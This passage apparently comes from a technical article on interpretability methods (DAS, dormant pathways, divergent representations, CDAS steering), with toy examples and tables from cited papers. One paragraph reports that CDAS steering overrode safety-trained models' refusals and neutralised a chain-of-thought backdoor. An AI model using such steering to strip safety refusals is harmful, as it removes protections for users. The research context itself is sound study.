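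All these tests used new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in training. When the researchers trained on one set of names and tested on another, the RevNet failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still scored perfectly, and the linear map scored reasonably high. An untrained model represents each name by an unrelated random vector, so what the map learns about "Juana" is probably useless for a name outside its training set. In a trained model, the states for different names have more in common.

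### Features that a rotation cannot isolate

These experiments favour linear maps, but a linear map will miss a variable that the network doesn't store linearly. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found such a case in gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state. They trained the GRUs to memorise and repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers in the state, stored each token's identity in the direction of a vector and the token's position in the vector's size. The researchers call this an onion representation, because each position forms a layer of a different size.

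A made-up example with two tokens, A and B, shows why a rotation can't separate the positions. Let the first position add 1 to the state for an A and −1 for a B, and let the second position add 0.1 or −0.1. The four possible sequences are then four points on one line:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| A A | 1.1 |
| A B | 0.9 |
| B A | −0.9 |
| B B | −1.1 |

With A A as the base and B B as the source, replacing only the first token should give B A, or −0.9. But the line has only one direction, so swapping along it gives −1.1, which encodes the entire source sequence, B B. A non-linear map could separate the sign, which encodes the first token, from the remainder, which encodes the second. The network in this example stores two variables, but DAS would fail to isolate either.

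It is less clear how often this happens in language models. Csordás and colleagues' larger GRUs, with 128 or more numbers in the state, learned a separate linear subspace for each position, though the researchers found these networks compatible with onion-like mechanisms too. Sutter and colleagues cite further evidence of non-linear features, including work in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. But a feature's shape alone doesn't prevent DAS from working. A circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace, and if nothing else occupies that subspace, an ordinary swap of both dimensions will transfer the day.

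Geiger, Harding and Icard write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This offers some reassurance to users of DAS, but most of the searches used linear methods, which were very unlikely to find one.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers can require linear maps, which limits how much of the answer the map can supply but assumes that the network represents features linearly, which they may have wanted to test. If they allow more flexible maps, a high IIA may come from the map, and there is no accepted rule for how much flexibility is too much. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features. They point out that researchers never settled the same argument about probes, where a complex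 probe may learn a task that the network never used.

Linear maps also carry some of this risk. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even an orthogonal matrix can learn some of the task. A linear map can also succeed through dormant directions, which don't vary with the inputs being compared but can change the output.

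### Does generalisation answer the objection?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but deny that it makes this kind of analysis worthless. They connect it to an older debate in which the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose definition, physical systems implement computations far too easily. A common reply was that an implementation must also reproduce what would happen if parts of the system were changed. The theorem shows that even this stricter requirement can be met trivially, since the alignments it constructs give the right result after every swap.

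They answer by separating implementation from explanation. On a common philosophical view of causal explanation, explaining a system means knowing how to control it and what would happen if things were different. A perfect alignment provides both kinds of knowledge in principle, however strange the map is. They are therefore inclined to say that the network implements the algorithm, but that not every true claim of implementation explains much. A good explanation must also predict behaviour not yet observed, such as the network's answers on new kinds of input or its behaviour after further training.

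Sutter and colleagues also cite Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald's *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) for the point that whether a successful swap is an illusion depends on how causality is defined. That argument concerns earlier criticism of DAS, but it can be extended to the theorem. If causality means only that the swap controls the output, the constructed maps count as causal. A researcher who wants to know how the network normally reaches its answer needs a stricter definition.

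This reply is a large concession for interpretability, because researchers usually report a high IIA as evidence about how a network works. On this account, the score alone establishes only that someone with the right map could control the output. Evidence about how the network works must then come mainly from generalisation, and the strength of that evidence depends on what is new in the test.

Testing on new examples of the same kind will detect a map that has memorised its training pairs, but not one that has learned to compute the task itself. The RevNet on the untrained equality network passed this test with a score of over 80%, and the RevNets in the three-pair task passed it with the wrong algorithm.

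New names are a harder test, and the untrained Pythia model failed it, as it should. But the RevNet's perfect score on the trained model is still ambiguous, because the RevNet could succeed on new names in two ways. It may have found a variable that the model uses for the order of the names, or it may have computed the order itself from other information in the model's states.

Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a broader kind of generalisation. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, the same method should work with arrows once the child can tell up from down. They argue that an alignment is likely to predict such cases only if its variables are native to how the system works, which an arbitrary map's variables won't be. As an example, they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and found that this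 helped predict model behaviour on variants of a task. In the price game, a variant might give the amount in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

This is encouraging for linear maps, but it doesn't settle how flexible a map should be allowed to be. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect researchers will also have to deal with more complicated geometries, citing 2026 work by Karkada and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues. They also think the right restriction may differ across tasks and kinds of system.

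This kind of test is most informative on inputs the network gets wrong. A map that computes the task itself can give the right counterfactual answer even when the network can't, so its score won't predict the network's errors. The Pythia results fit this pattern, since the linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy and the eight-layer RevNet's did not. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis for this task, but that they can't formalize the intuition.

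## Can a trained direction work through a pathway the network does not normally use?

A trained intervention that swaps activations along a single direction has little room to memorise labels or compute answers, but it can still produce the right output through a pathway the network does not use on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, trace this to directions that combine two parts. The first part, which they call causally disconnected, varies with the input but has no effect on later layers. The second is dormant: later layers would respond to it, but it hardly varies between inputs. Swapping either part alone changes almost nothing. Swapping along their sum uses the variation in the first part to move the activation along the second, which changes the output as if the researcher had changed the feature itself.

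### A network with three neurons

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes a number x and outputs the same number. Its hidden state is x times (1, 0, 1), and it reads the output along (0, 2, 1):

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

Neuron 1 receives x but doesn't affect the output. Neuron 2 would count double in the output, but it is always 0. So x reaches the output only through neuron 3.

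Let x be 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run. The states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and a swap that transfers x should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What the researcher swaps | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The part along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two states differ by 4/√2 along the direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The change to neuron 1 has no effect, but neuron 2 counts double, so the change there raises the output by 4. Neuron 3 still holds the old value of x. The swap gives the expected output for every pair of inputs in the same way, so this direction has an IIA of 100%, although the network never sends x through neuron 2.

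The two parts can have unequal weights. If the direction is at an angle α to neuron 1, the swap moves neuron 2 by cos α · sin α times the difference in neuron 1. This product is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals one half. An optimiser that maximises the effect through this route will therefore tend towards equal weights.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. Wang and colleagues (2023) had already worked out by hand how the model does this. At the last token, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream that amounts to "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name", depending on which name appears twice. Name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal, attend to the remaining name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between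 the two groups but contributes very little to the task, so it is a good place to look for a false positive.

A typical pair of prompts is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with the first two names reversed. The correct completion of both is "Mary". If a swap transfers only the position signal, the model excludes "Mary" instead of "John" and outputs "John".

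The researchers trained a one-dimensional DAS at two sites above the last token. One was the 3,072 hidden numbers inside the layer 8 MLP, and the other was the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on new names, objects and places, in a sentence template that had not appeared in training. Their main score is the share of the logit difference between the two names that the swap removes:

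drop = 1 − (difference after the swap) / (difference before)

A drop of 100% means the model scores the two names equally, a drop above 100% means it scores the wrong name higher, and a negative drop means it has become more confident in the right name. In the table, the connected part of a direction is what remains after removing its disconnected part.

| What the researchers swapped | Drop in logit difference | IIA |
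|---|---|---|
| **MLP in layer 8** | | |
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| **Residual stream after layer 8** | | |
| Whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The average logit difference before a swap is about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Removing 46.7% of that leaves odds of about 6 to 1. The trained MLP direction thus moves the model a long way towards "John", though it rarely changes which name comes first. Copying all 3,072 numbers makes the model slightly more confident in "Mary". Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction works through a dormant pathway, while they accept the residual-stream direction as one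 that the model really uses. (The accepted direction also has a larger effect than the whole state, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out.)

### How to test for a dormant part

The most direct test is to remove the disconnected part and repeat the swap. This part is easy to find in the MLP. A weight matrix turns the 3,072 hidden numbers into the 768 that the layer adds to the residual stream, so it must map at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. Removing the part of the trained direction that lies in those dimensions reduces the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%. The removal should have made little difference if the model used the trained direction.

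Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so Makelov and colleagues treated as connected just the 192 dimensions that three name mover heads use to decide where to attend. Removing the rest of the trained direction lowered the drop only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

They also checked which part of the MLP direction varies. The disconnected part separates the two name orders much more clearly than the connected part, as their explanation predicts.

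The researchers also tested what the MLP normally adds to the residual stream. They used gradients of the attention scores, without training on the model's answers, to calculate the direction there that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Along this direction, the MLP's output depends only weakly on the name order in unmodified runs, but strongly and in the opposite sense after the swap. The accepted direction has a cosine of 0.78 with the calculated one, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Among all heads and MLPs, only the heads known to send the position signal write to the accepted direction differently for the two name orders. This agreement is better evidence than the high IIA because it does not come from optimising the output.

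The last test enlarged the swap by splitting each direction of a 100-dimensional DAS in the MLP into a connected and a disconnected part, then swapping all 200 dimensions. This transfers everything that the original swap did and more, but the drop fell from 62% to 17%. The same step in the residual stream changed the drop only from 190% to 200%. The MLP drop shrank because each part now takes its own value from the source, and the dormant part has nearly the same value there as in the base. In the three-neuron network, swapping neurons 1 and 2 together likewise gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1.

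### Does it matter what the layer has learned?

Makelov and colleagues tested whether the layer 8 MLP might contribute after all by building a second MLP with random weights and feeding it the same residual stream. They trained a direction in its hidden activations, then added the change that the swap caused in its output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the direction in the real MLP did. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so a direction of this kind is better evidence of where a layer sits in the network than of what it computes.

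They expect such directions in every MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. Two conditions are enough:

- Some direction in the MLP's hidden numbers must produce an output along the direction that the later component reads. One exists whenever the MLP's output matrix has full rank, and the researchers found that it does in GPT-2.
- Some disconnected direction must vary with the feature. The MLP receives the feature from the residual stream, so this only requires that its non-linear step does not scramble the information. In GPT-2 Small, the geometry of the states before that step predicted their geometry in the disconnected dimensions well, with an r² of about 0.8 or more in every layer but the first.

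This argument strongly supports the claim that such directions exist, but it gives weaker support for any claim about how often they mislead researchers. The experiments cover two tasks, and the size of the effect will depend on how strongly the feature varies in the disconnected dimensions.

### Facts and rank-one edits

The second task was factual recall in GPT-2-XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP so that swapping it at the last token of the subject would, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The swap often succeeded in many layers, but it almost always failed when they swapped only the connected part of the direction. Replacing the MLP's whole state had a negligible effect.

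Such a swap is closely related to ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the MLP's output matrix W. The change has rank one, so it can be written as

W′ = W + p qᵀ

where p and q are vectors. On a hidden state h, the edit adds (q·h) p to the MLP's output. A swap along a direction a adds ((s − b)·a) Wa, where b and s are again the base and source states. If p equals this second expression and q satisfies q·b = 1, the edit and the swap change the output for the base state in exactly the same way. The edit also applies at every other token, but in the researchers' tests this made almost no difference to the answer.

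The paper also did the reverse, approximating ROME edits with interventions on a single direction. In layers 20 to 35, the interventions and the edits were very similar. Each intervention was scored by the fraction of the probability not already on the new answer that it moved there. Without the disconnected part, this score was below 0.001 for every edit.

An edit is allowed to change how a model works, so it is not a defect if ROME uses a dormant pathway. However, a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the fact. The link between edits and swaps may explain why edits also work in layers where other methods do not locate the fact.

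### Can a desirable explanation fail the same test?

The developers of DAS replied within months. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra and agree that such directions will be common in MLPs. They reject the word "illusion", and regard these directions as discoveries about how a network's states are arranged. (The two camps overlap. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) cites the conference version of the original paper with Geiger as a co-author.)

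Their central objection is that the test for a dormant part can reject good explanations. In the three-neuron network, everyone agrees that neuron 3 carries x. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into

- a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is parallel to the output weights (0, 2, 1)
- a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which is perpendicular to them

Wu and colleagues repeat the swap with the connected part alone. The states differ by (4, 0, 4), so the swap adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) to the base state and raises the output from 1 to 1.8. This is only 20% of the original effect, so neuron 3 would count as an illusion by this test.

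The 20% figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length, but the partial swap normally uses a direction of length one. Rescaling the connected part to (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives a new state of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so neuron 3 passes. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this network it removes the problem. However, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes with rescaling. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as neuron 3. Neither version of the test distinguishes the two directions here, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion even though their own calculation is open to question.

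They also argue, more generally, that nothing in training forces the directions in which a network's states vary across inputs to match the directions that later layers respond to. A direction that the network does use will therefore usually have a component that later layers ignore, and so will a single neuron or any other part that a researcher swaps without training. A test that penalises every such component requires a match that training does not enforce.

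### Were the practical cases a product of the method?

Wu and colleagues also argue that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. On the names task, the MLP direction has an IIA of 4.2%, while the model gets about 91% of the answers right. They would report an IIA this low as a failure to find anything. In their Alpaca study, IIA was around 85%.

The 46.7% comes from a score based on log odds, which can change without changing the answer. In Wu and colleagues' example, a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a drop of about 50%. The warning is fair, but the example is far from the actual case, where the odds fell from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the score on the grounds that several heads jointly send the position signal, so one component may contribute substantially without being able to change the answer alone. Three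 components with an effect of this size would change it.

The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. With one pair, the experiment tests only whether the model returns the source's answer, and many directions could make it do so. Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on others, and they doubt that these directions would work for other facts. So the experiment shows how easily DAS can go wrong when used badly, but it gives little evidence about directions that generalise. This criticism applies less to the link with rank-one edits, because ROME edits one fact at a time.

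They also object to comparing which part varies more, since a pattern in activations does not necessarily affect the output. That is true, but Makelov and colleagues also removed the disconnected part and measured the effect.

Finally, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the names task themselves, with 200 training pairs and IIA as the score. A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached about 70%, and one in the MLP's hidden numbers about 4%. IIA was 0% at the MLP's input and output in every layer. Within layer 8, IIA rose from 11% at the layer's input to 48% at the output of its attention part and 69% after the whole layer. The two most important heads in this layer were the two that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. A researcher who looked for high IIA would therefore have found the signal in the right place and ignored the MLP.

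### What remains in dispute

The two groups agree on the geometry and the measurements but disagree about whether a direction like (1, 1, 0)/√2 can be wrong even though swapping it controls the output perfectly.

Makelov and colleagues point out the difficulty themselves. A researcher can describe the same three-neuron network with rotated axes:

- d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2
- d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

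Along these axes, the state is x times (0.71, −1.22, 0), and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73). The supposedly false direction, d₁, now carries x to the output, while d₂ varies but has no effect and d₃ is dormant. Neuron 3 is now a mixture of the disconnected d₂ and the dormant d₃.

Wu and colleagues use a similar rotation to write the network's computation as x − x + x. The first x comes from the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the −x from the perpendicular direction in the plane of neurons 1 and 2, and the last x from neuron 3. Replacing only the first term with the source's value gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this view, the network contains two copies of x and a term that cancels one of them, and the swap replaces one of the copies.

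Makelov and colleagues give three answers for GPT-2. First, a rotation that made the MLP direction look real would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components. They consider the boundaries between components meaningful because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work. This is reasonable, but it assumes that researchers already know the right way to divide the network into units.

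Second, they find it implausible that networks contain many strong features that cancel almost exactly. This argument is less convincing because in any layer with a disconnected and a dormant direction, the sum and difference of the two directions form such a pair, without any unlikely coincidence in training.

The third answer comes from the random MLP, which the reply does not discuss. If a direction in an untrained layer works better than one in the trained layer, the trained layer's direction is hardly evidence of something that layer learned to do. It may still show which changes would control the model. The dispute therefore depends on which claim is being made. Swapping the MLP direction does change the answer to a limited extent, but GPT-2 very probably does not send the position signal through this MLP.

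The two groups give compatible advice. Wu and colleagues want many training examples, separate test examples and a high IIA. Makelov and colleagues recommend training in a bottleneck, above all the residual stream, and confirming the result with evidence other than the effect on the output. In a bottleneck, no earlier component can send the feature past the intervention. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice. It also chooses subspaces for being nearly independent of each other rather than for having a large effect, so its search is not rewarded for combining a varying direction with a dormant one. A bottleneck alone does not rule out such a combination, since the hidden layer of the three-neuron network is also a bottleneck.

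### States that no input produces

Creating a state that no input can produce is not enough to discredit an intervention. Every input gives the three-neuron network a state of the form (x, 0, x). The swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 produces (3, 2, 1) and swapping neuron 3 produces (1, 0, 5), so both interventions create states that don't fit this form.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, ask when it matters that an intervention produces states outside the natural range. They first show that such states are almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around zero. If the base is (0, r) and the source is (r, 0), replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The only convex shape for which this can never happen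 is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

They then measured the effect in language models for three methods: adding a difference of means, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS in the Alpaca setting. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one cloud must move, on average, to turn it into another. For all three methods, the changed states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other. Two of these methods are fitted, so the problem does not come from training on the output. It also does not require large changes. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a swap along one direction never moves the base state by more than the full difference between the two states, yet it can still activate a dormant pathway.

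Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it makes no difference to the computation that the researcher's claim is about. For a function ψ and a set of states X, these are the changes v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

Whether a divergence is harmless therefore depends on the claim. In the three-neuron network, the natural state for x = 5 is (5, 0, 5). One swap produces a state that differs from it by (−4, 0, 0) and the other by (−2, 2, −4), and neither difference affects the output. Both are harmless for a claim about the output alone, but the second is not harmless for a claim about which neuron carries x, because neuron 2 now supplies 4 of the 5 units.

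### Hidden pathways and delayed effects

A divergence is harmful, in Grant and colleagues' terms, if it activates a pathway that is silent on natural inputs and this undermines the claim. They illustrate this with a difference of means in a small network with four inputs and three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

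| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the difference makes the network answer "A" for both B states. The first changes only through u₃, which is zero for every natural state, while the second changes through u₁, which a natural A state also uses. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count two successes and miss that the first is not evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

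Grant and colleagues suggest moving the changed state to the nearest point between natural A states. For the first B state, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where u₃ is zero again and the network no longer answers "A". They take this as confirmation that the effect came from the divergence. This control is too strict, because a state between natural ones can itself be unnatural. The point is the average of the two natural A states, yet the network doesn't classify it as A.

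A hidden pathway can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, whose score is u₃ + c − 1, where c is a number from the context. On natural states, C can win only if c exceeds 1.25. After the intervention on the first B state, u₃ is 0.5, so C wins once c exceeds 0.75. If c is below 0.75 in every test prompt, the intervention looks perfectly successful. No one can test every context, so Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how far their interventions push states from the natural distribution and to test the interventions in varied contexts.

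These examples prove that harmful divergence is possible but do not show how common it is. The measurements in language models show only that the states diverge, not that any published conclusion is wrong.

### Training towards natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS loss, the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they find natural inputs on which the causal model's variables have the values that the swap should produce. The average state on these inputs, h*, serves as a target for the changed state h′:

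L_CL = ½ ‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h*)

L = L_DAS + ε · L_CL

The first term of L_CL penalises distance from the target, the second rewards pointing in the same direction, and ε sets the weight of the whole penalty.

In the three-neuron example, h* is (5, 0, 5). L_CL is 11.6 for the state from the false direction, (3, 2, 1), and 7.6 for the state from swapping neuron 3. Both states give the right output, so the ordinary loss cannot separate them, but L_CL favours swapping neuron 3. It favours the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 even more, because swapping along it reproduces (5, 0, 5) exactly, although that direction includes neuron 1, which does not affect the output. L_CL therefore steers the search away from the dormant neuron and towards directions in which natural states vary, whether or not the network uses those directions.

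In the Boundless DAS experiment on the price game, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. This suggests that at least some of the divergence was unnecessary for the result. However, the method needs suitable natural examples. The existing dataset contained few, so the researchers had to generate one for each swap.

Another version compares only the parts of the states assigned to the causal variables. Without the DAS loss, it does not use the network's output, so it amounts to a fitted intervention. On an artificial task with ten classes, two relevant dimensions and 16 noise dimensions, it still reached an IIA of 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for DAS, and reduced the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007.

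The differences were larger when the researchers learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another, and in this test the new loss did better than DAS. Across 30 training runs, the distance measured in training explained 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes, and larger distances went with lower IIA. But these runs come from one artificial task and differ in the loss they used, so the correlation may not hold for language models.

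Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and that they have no general way to tell the two apart. Even a small remaining divergence may activate a hidden pathway.

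## Why can a trained part of a state move the output more than the whole state?

Swapping activations along the residual-stream direction that Makelov, Lange and Nanda accept as genuine changed GPT-2's output more than copying the whole state did. This is odd, because copying the whole state transfers everything the swap does. Larger gaps are common. On CausalGym, a grammar benchmark by Arora and colleagues, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching.

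Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching as a reference because it involves no training and transfers whatever the network has computed at the site. A trained intervention's excess is the amount by which its effect exceeds this reference, and they argue that most of it comes from the training objective. Their paper is a new preprint. A proof checker has verified its theorems, so the mathematics is better supported than the measurements, which come from their own runs.

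### When the rest of the state pushes back

Let z be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, and let Δ = s − b be the difference between the two states. The gradient of z with respect to the state, w, gives the rate at which z rises along each dimension. To first order, which means ignoring any curvature in the later layers, the two interventions change z by

whole state: w·Δ

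part along a direction d of length one: (w·d)(d·Δ)

The factor w·d measures how strongly the output responds to the direction, and d·Δ measures how far the two states differ along it. Now take a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, d₂ and so on. The difference Δ is the sum of its parts along them, so

w·Δ = Σ_j (w·d_j)(d_j·Δ)

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can move the output more than the whole does only if the other parts together push it in the opposite direction.

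Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. The state changes by Δ = (1, 0), and the gradient is w = (1, 1), at 45 degrees to Δ.

| What the researcher swaps | Change in the state | Change in z |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.207 |
| The part along (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.207 |

The direction in the third row lies halfway between Δ and w. Swapping along it loses 0.15 of the change in the first coordinate but adds 0.35 to the second, which the input does not change. The perpendicular direction in the last row only moves the second coordinate back to where it was. No second feature opposes the first here. The direction (1, 0) carries the variable, but it is not the direction with the largest effect.

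The size of the possible excess depends on the angle θ between Δ and w. For a direction at an angle φ from Δ towards w, the effect is

|w||Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½ |w||Δ| [cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)]

This is largest at φ = θ/2. The whole-state effect is |w||Δ| cos θ, and dividing by it gives

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The best direction moves the log odds as far as the whole state does when the angle is zero, 1.207 times as far at 45 degrees, and 1.5 times as far at 60 degrees. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle at the last state before the output, on tasks with two possible answers, and found a median of 79.7 degrees, where the ratio is 3.3. Half of the measured angles lie between 73.1 and 83.2 degrees, where the ratio is between 2.2 and 4.7.

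As θ approaches 90 degrees, the whole-state effect falls to zero, but the halfway direction still has an effect of ½|w||Δ|. This geometry underlies the dispute about dormant pathways. Still, checking whether a direction has a larger effect than the whole state is a poor test for such a pathway. In the three-neuron network from that dispute, θ is about 72 degrees, so some direction has twice the effect of the whole state. But copying the disputed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, raises the output from 1 to 5, the same as copying the whole state.

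In practice, a single direction d is used for many pairs. Its average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) over the pairs. The whole-state effect is the sum of M's eigenvalues, and the best direction's effect is the largest eigenvalue. A researcher can therefore use gradients to compute, before training anything, how much more a single direction could move the output than the whole state does.

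The largest eigenvalue can also be smaller than the sum. Suppose one pair changes only the first coordinate and its output depends only on that coordinate, and a second pair does the same with the second coordinate. The whole-state effect is 1 for each pair, but no single direction has an average effect above ½ across the two pairs. Tasks with many different answers can behave like this. When all the pairs contrast the same two answers, they share almost the same w, and the formula with the angle applies.

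### What the training objective rewards

The network determines which effects are possible, and the objective selects one of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore group methods by what their objective requires of the effect:

- An effect-seeking objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Cross-entropy with the source's answer does this until the probability of that answer is close to 1.
- A target-aimed objective is lowest at a chosen effect. One example is the squared error (effect − T)², where T is the total effect, the change in z when the researcher replaces the whole input.
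- A representation-only objective ignores the effect of the intervention. Differences of means, linear probes and principal components belong here.

A swap can lower the cross-entropy loss by making the model more confident than it is on the source prompt. Suppose the unchanged source run gives "Rome" a probability of 0.60. Copying the whole final state reproduces this probability and gives a loss of −log 0.60 = 0.51. Swapping along a direction that raises the probability to 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05, so training moves toward that direction.

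A difference of means is not optimized for a larger effect. If every pair changes the state along one line, the difference of means recovers that line, and swapping along it has the same effect as copying the whole state. Swapping along w also has exactly this effect. Any direction between the two has a larger effect, but only an objective that rewards larger effects favors these directions.

### Matching a distribution instead of a label

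One way to remove the incentive is to train the swap towards what the model does on the source prompt. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of this kind, concept DAS (CDAS). It keeps the swap from DAS and changes the loss. Let p′ be the next-token probabilities in the changed run, q those in the unchanged source run, and m the average of the two. The loss for one token is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

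½ KL(p′ ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The loss is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it rises if the output is more confident than the source run's. If the answer has several tokens, the loss averages over them.

Bao and colleagues argue that existing steering methods overfit because they use strong objectives from fine-tuning, and that this sometimes makes the text unnatural. The steering method CDAS inserts values taken from real runs, so the data determine how strongly to steer, and the same direction can steer towards a concept or away from it.

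On AxBench, a steering benchmark, CDAS does not always outperform methods trained on preferences between outputs, though it may benefit more from increases in model size. In two safety case studies, it overrode the refusals of safety-trained models and neutralised a backdoor in a model's chain of thought, while preserving the models' general abilities. The reported results support CDAS more strongly as a way to limit side effects than as a generally better steering method.

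CDAS removes the reward for overshooting, but it does not work for locating variables. *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (Bao, 2026), a blog post by the method's first author, explains why. In the earlier multiple-choice example, swapping only the position of the right option should give "B". But the source run answers "X" and gives "B" almost no probability, so matching its distribution trains the swap towards the wrong answer. DAS does not have this problem because the researcher supplies "B" as the label.

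Bao tested this on Gemma-2 2B with tasks from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Task and variable | CDAS | DAS | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, letter | 89 (95) | 95 (97) | 61 (100) |
| Multiple choice, position | 63 (77) | 77 (93) | 44 (77) |
| Science questions, letter | 93 (97) | 88 (94) | 63 (100) |
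| Science questions, position | 42 (61) | 76 (88) | 43 (74) |
| Addition, carry | 27 (31) | 31 (35) | 29 (35) |

CDAS does about as well as DAS on the letter, which the source run itself outputs. It does much worse than DAS on the position, and no better than copying the whole state on the science questions. The carry result is less informative because DAS does not find the carry in this model either. Bao concludes that CDAS can only find variables directly tied to the output, and says that reviewers of an earlier version pointed out the mistake.

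### The last state before the output

Tanyel and Ayvaz first compared objectives at the final token's state after the last layer. The input affects the next token only through this state, so copying it has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, which is T.

They used 90 tasks on grammar, sentiment, facts and names, and fourteen models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. After they excluded cases with too few test pairs or no clearly positive T, 1,168 combinations of task and model remained. For each combination, they trained a one-dimensional DAS with different losses, using the same three random starts for each loss.

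| Loss | Effect of the trained direction |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | median of 1.64 to 3.00 T, depending on the model |
| CDAS divergence | median of 0.91 to 1.06 T, depending on the model |
| Squared error aimed at T | median distance of 3.0% from T over all cases |

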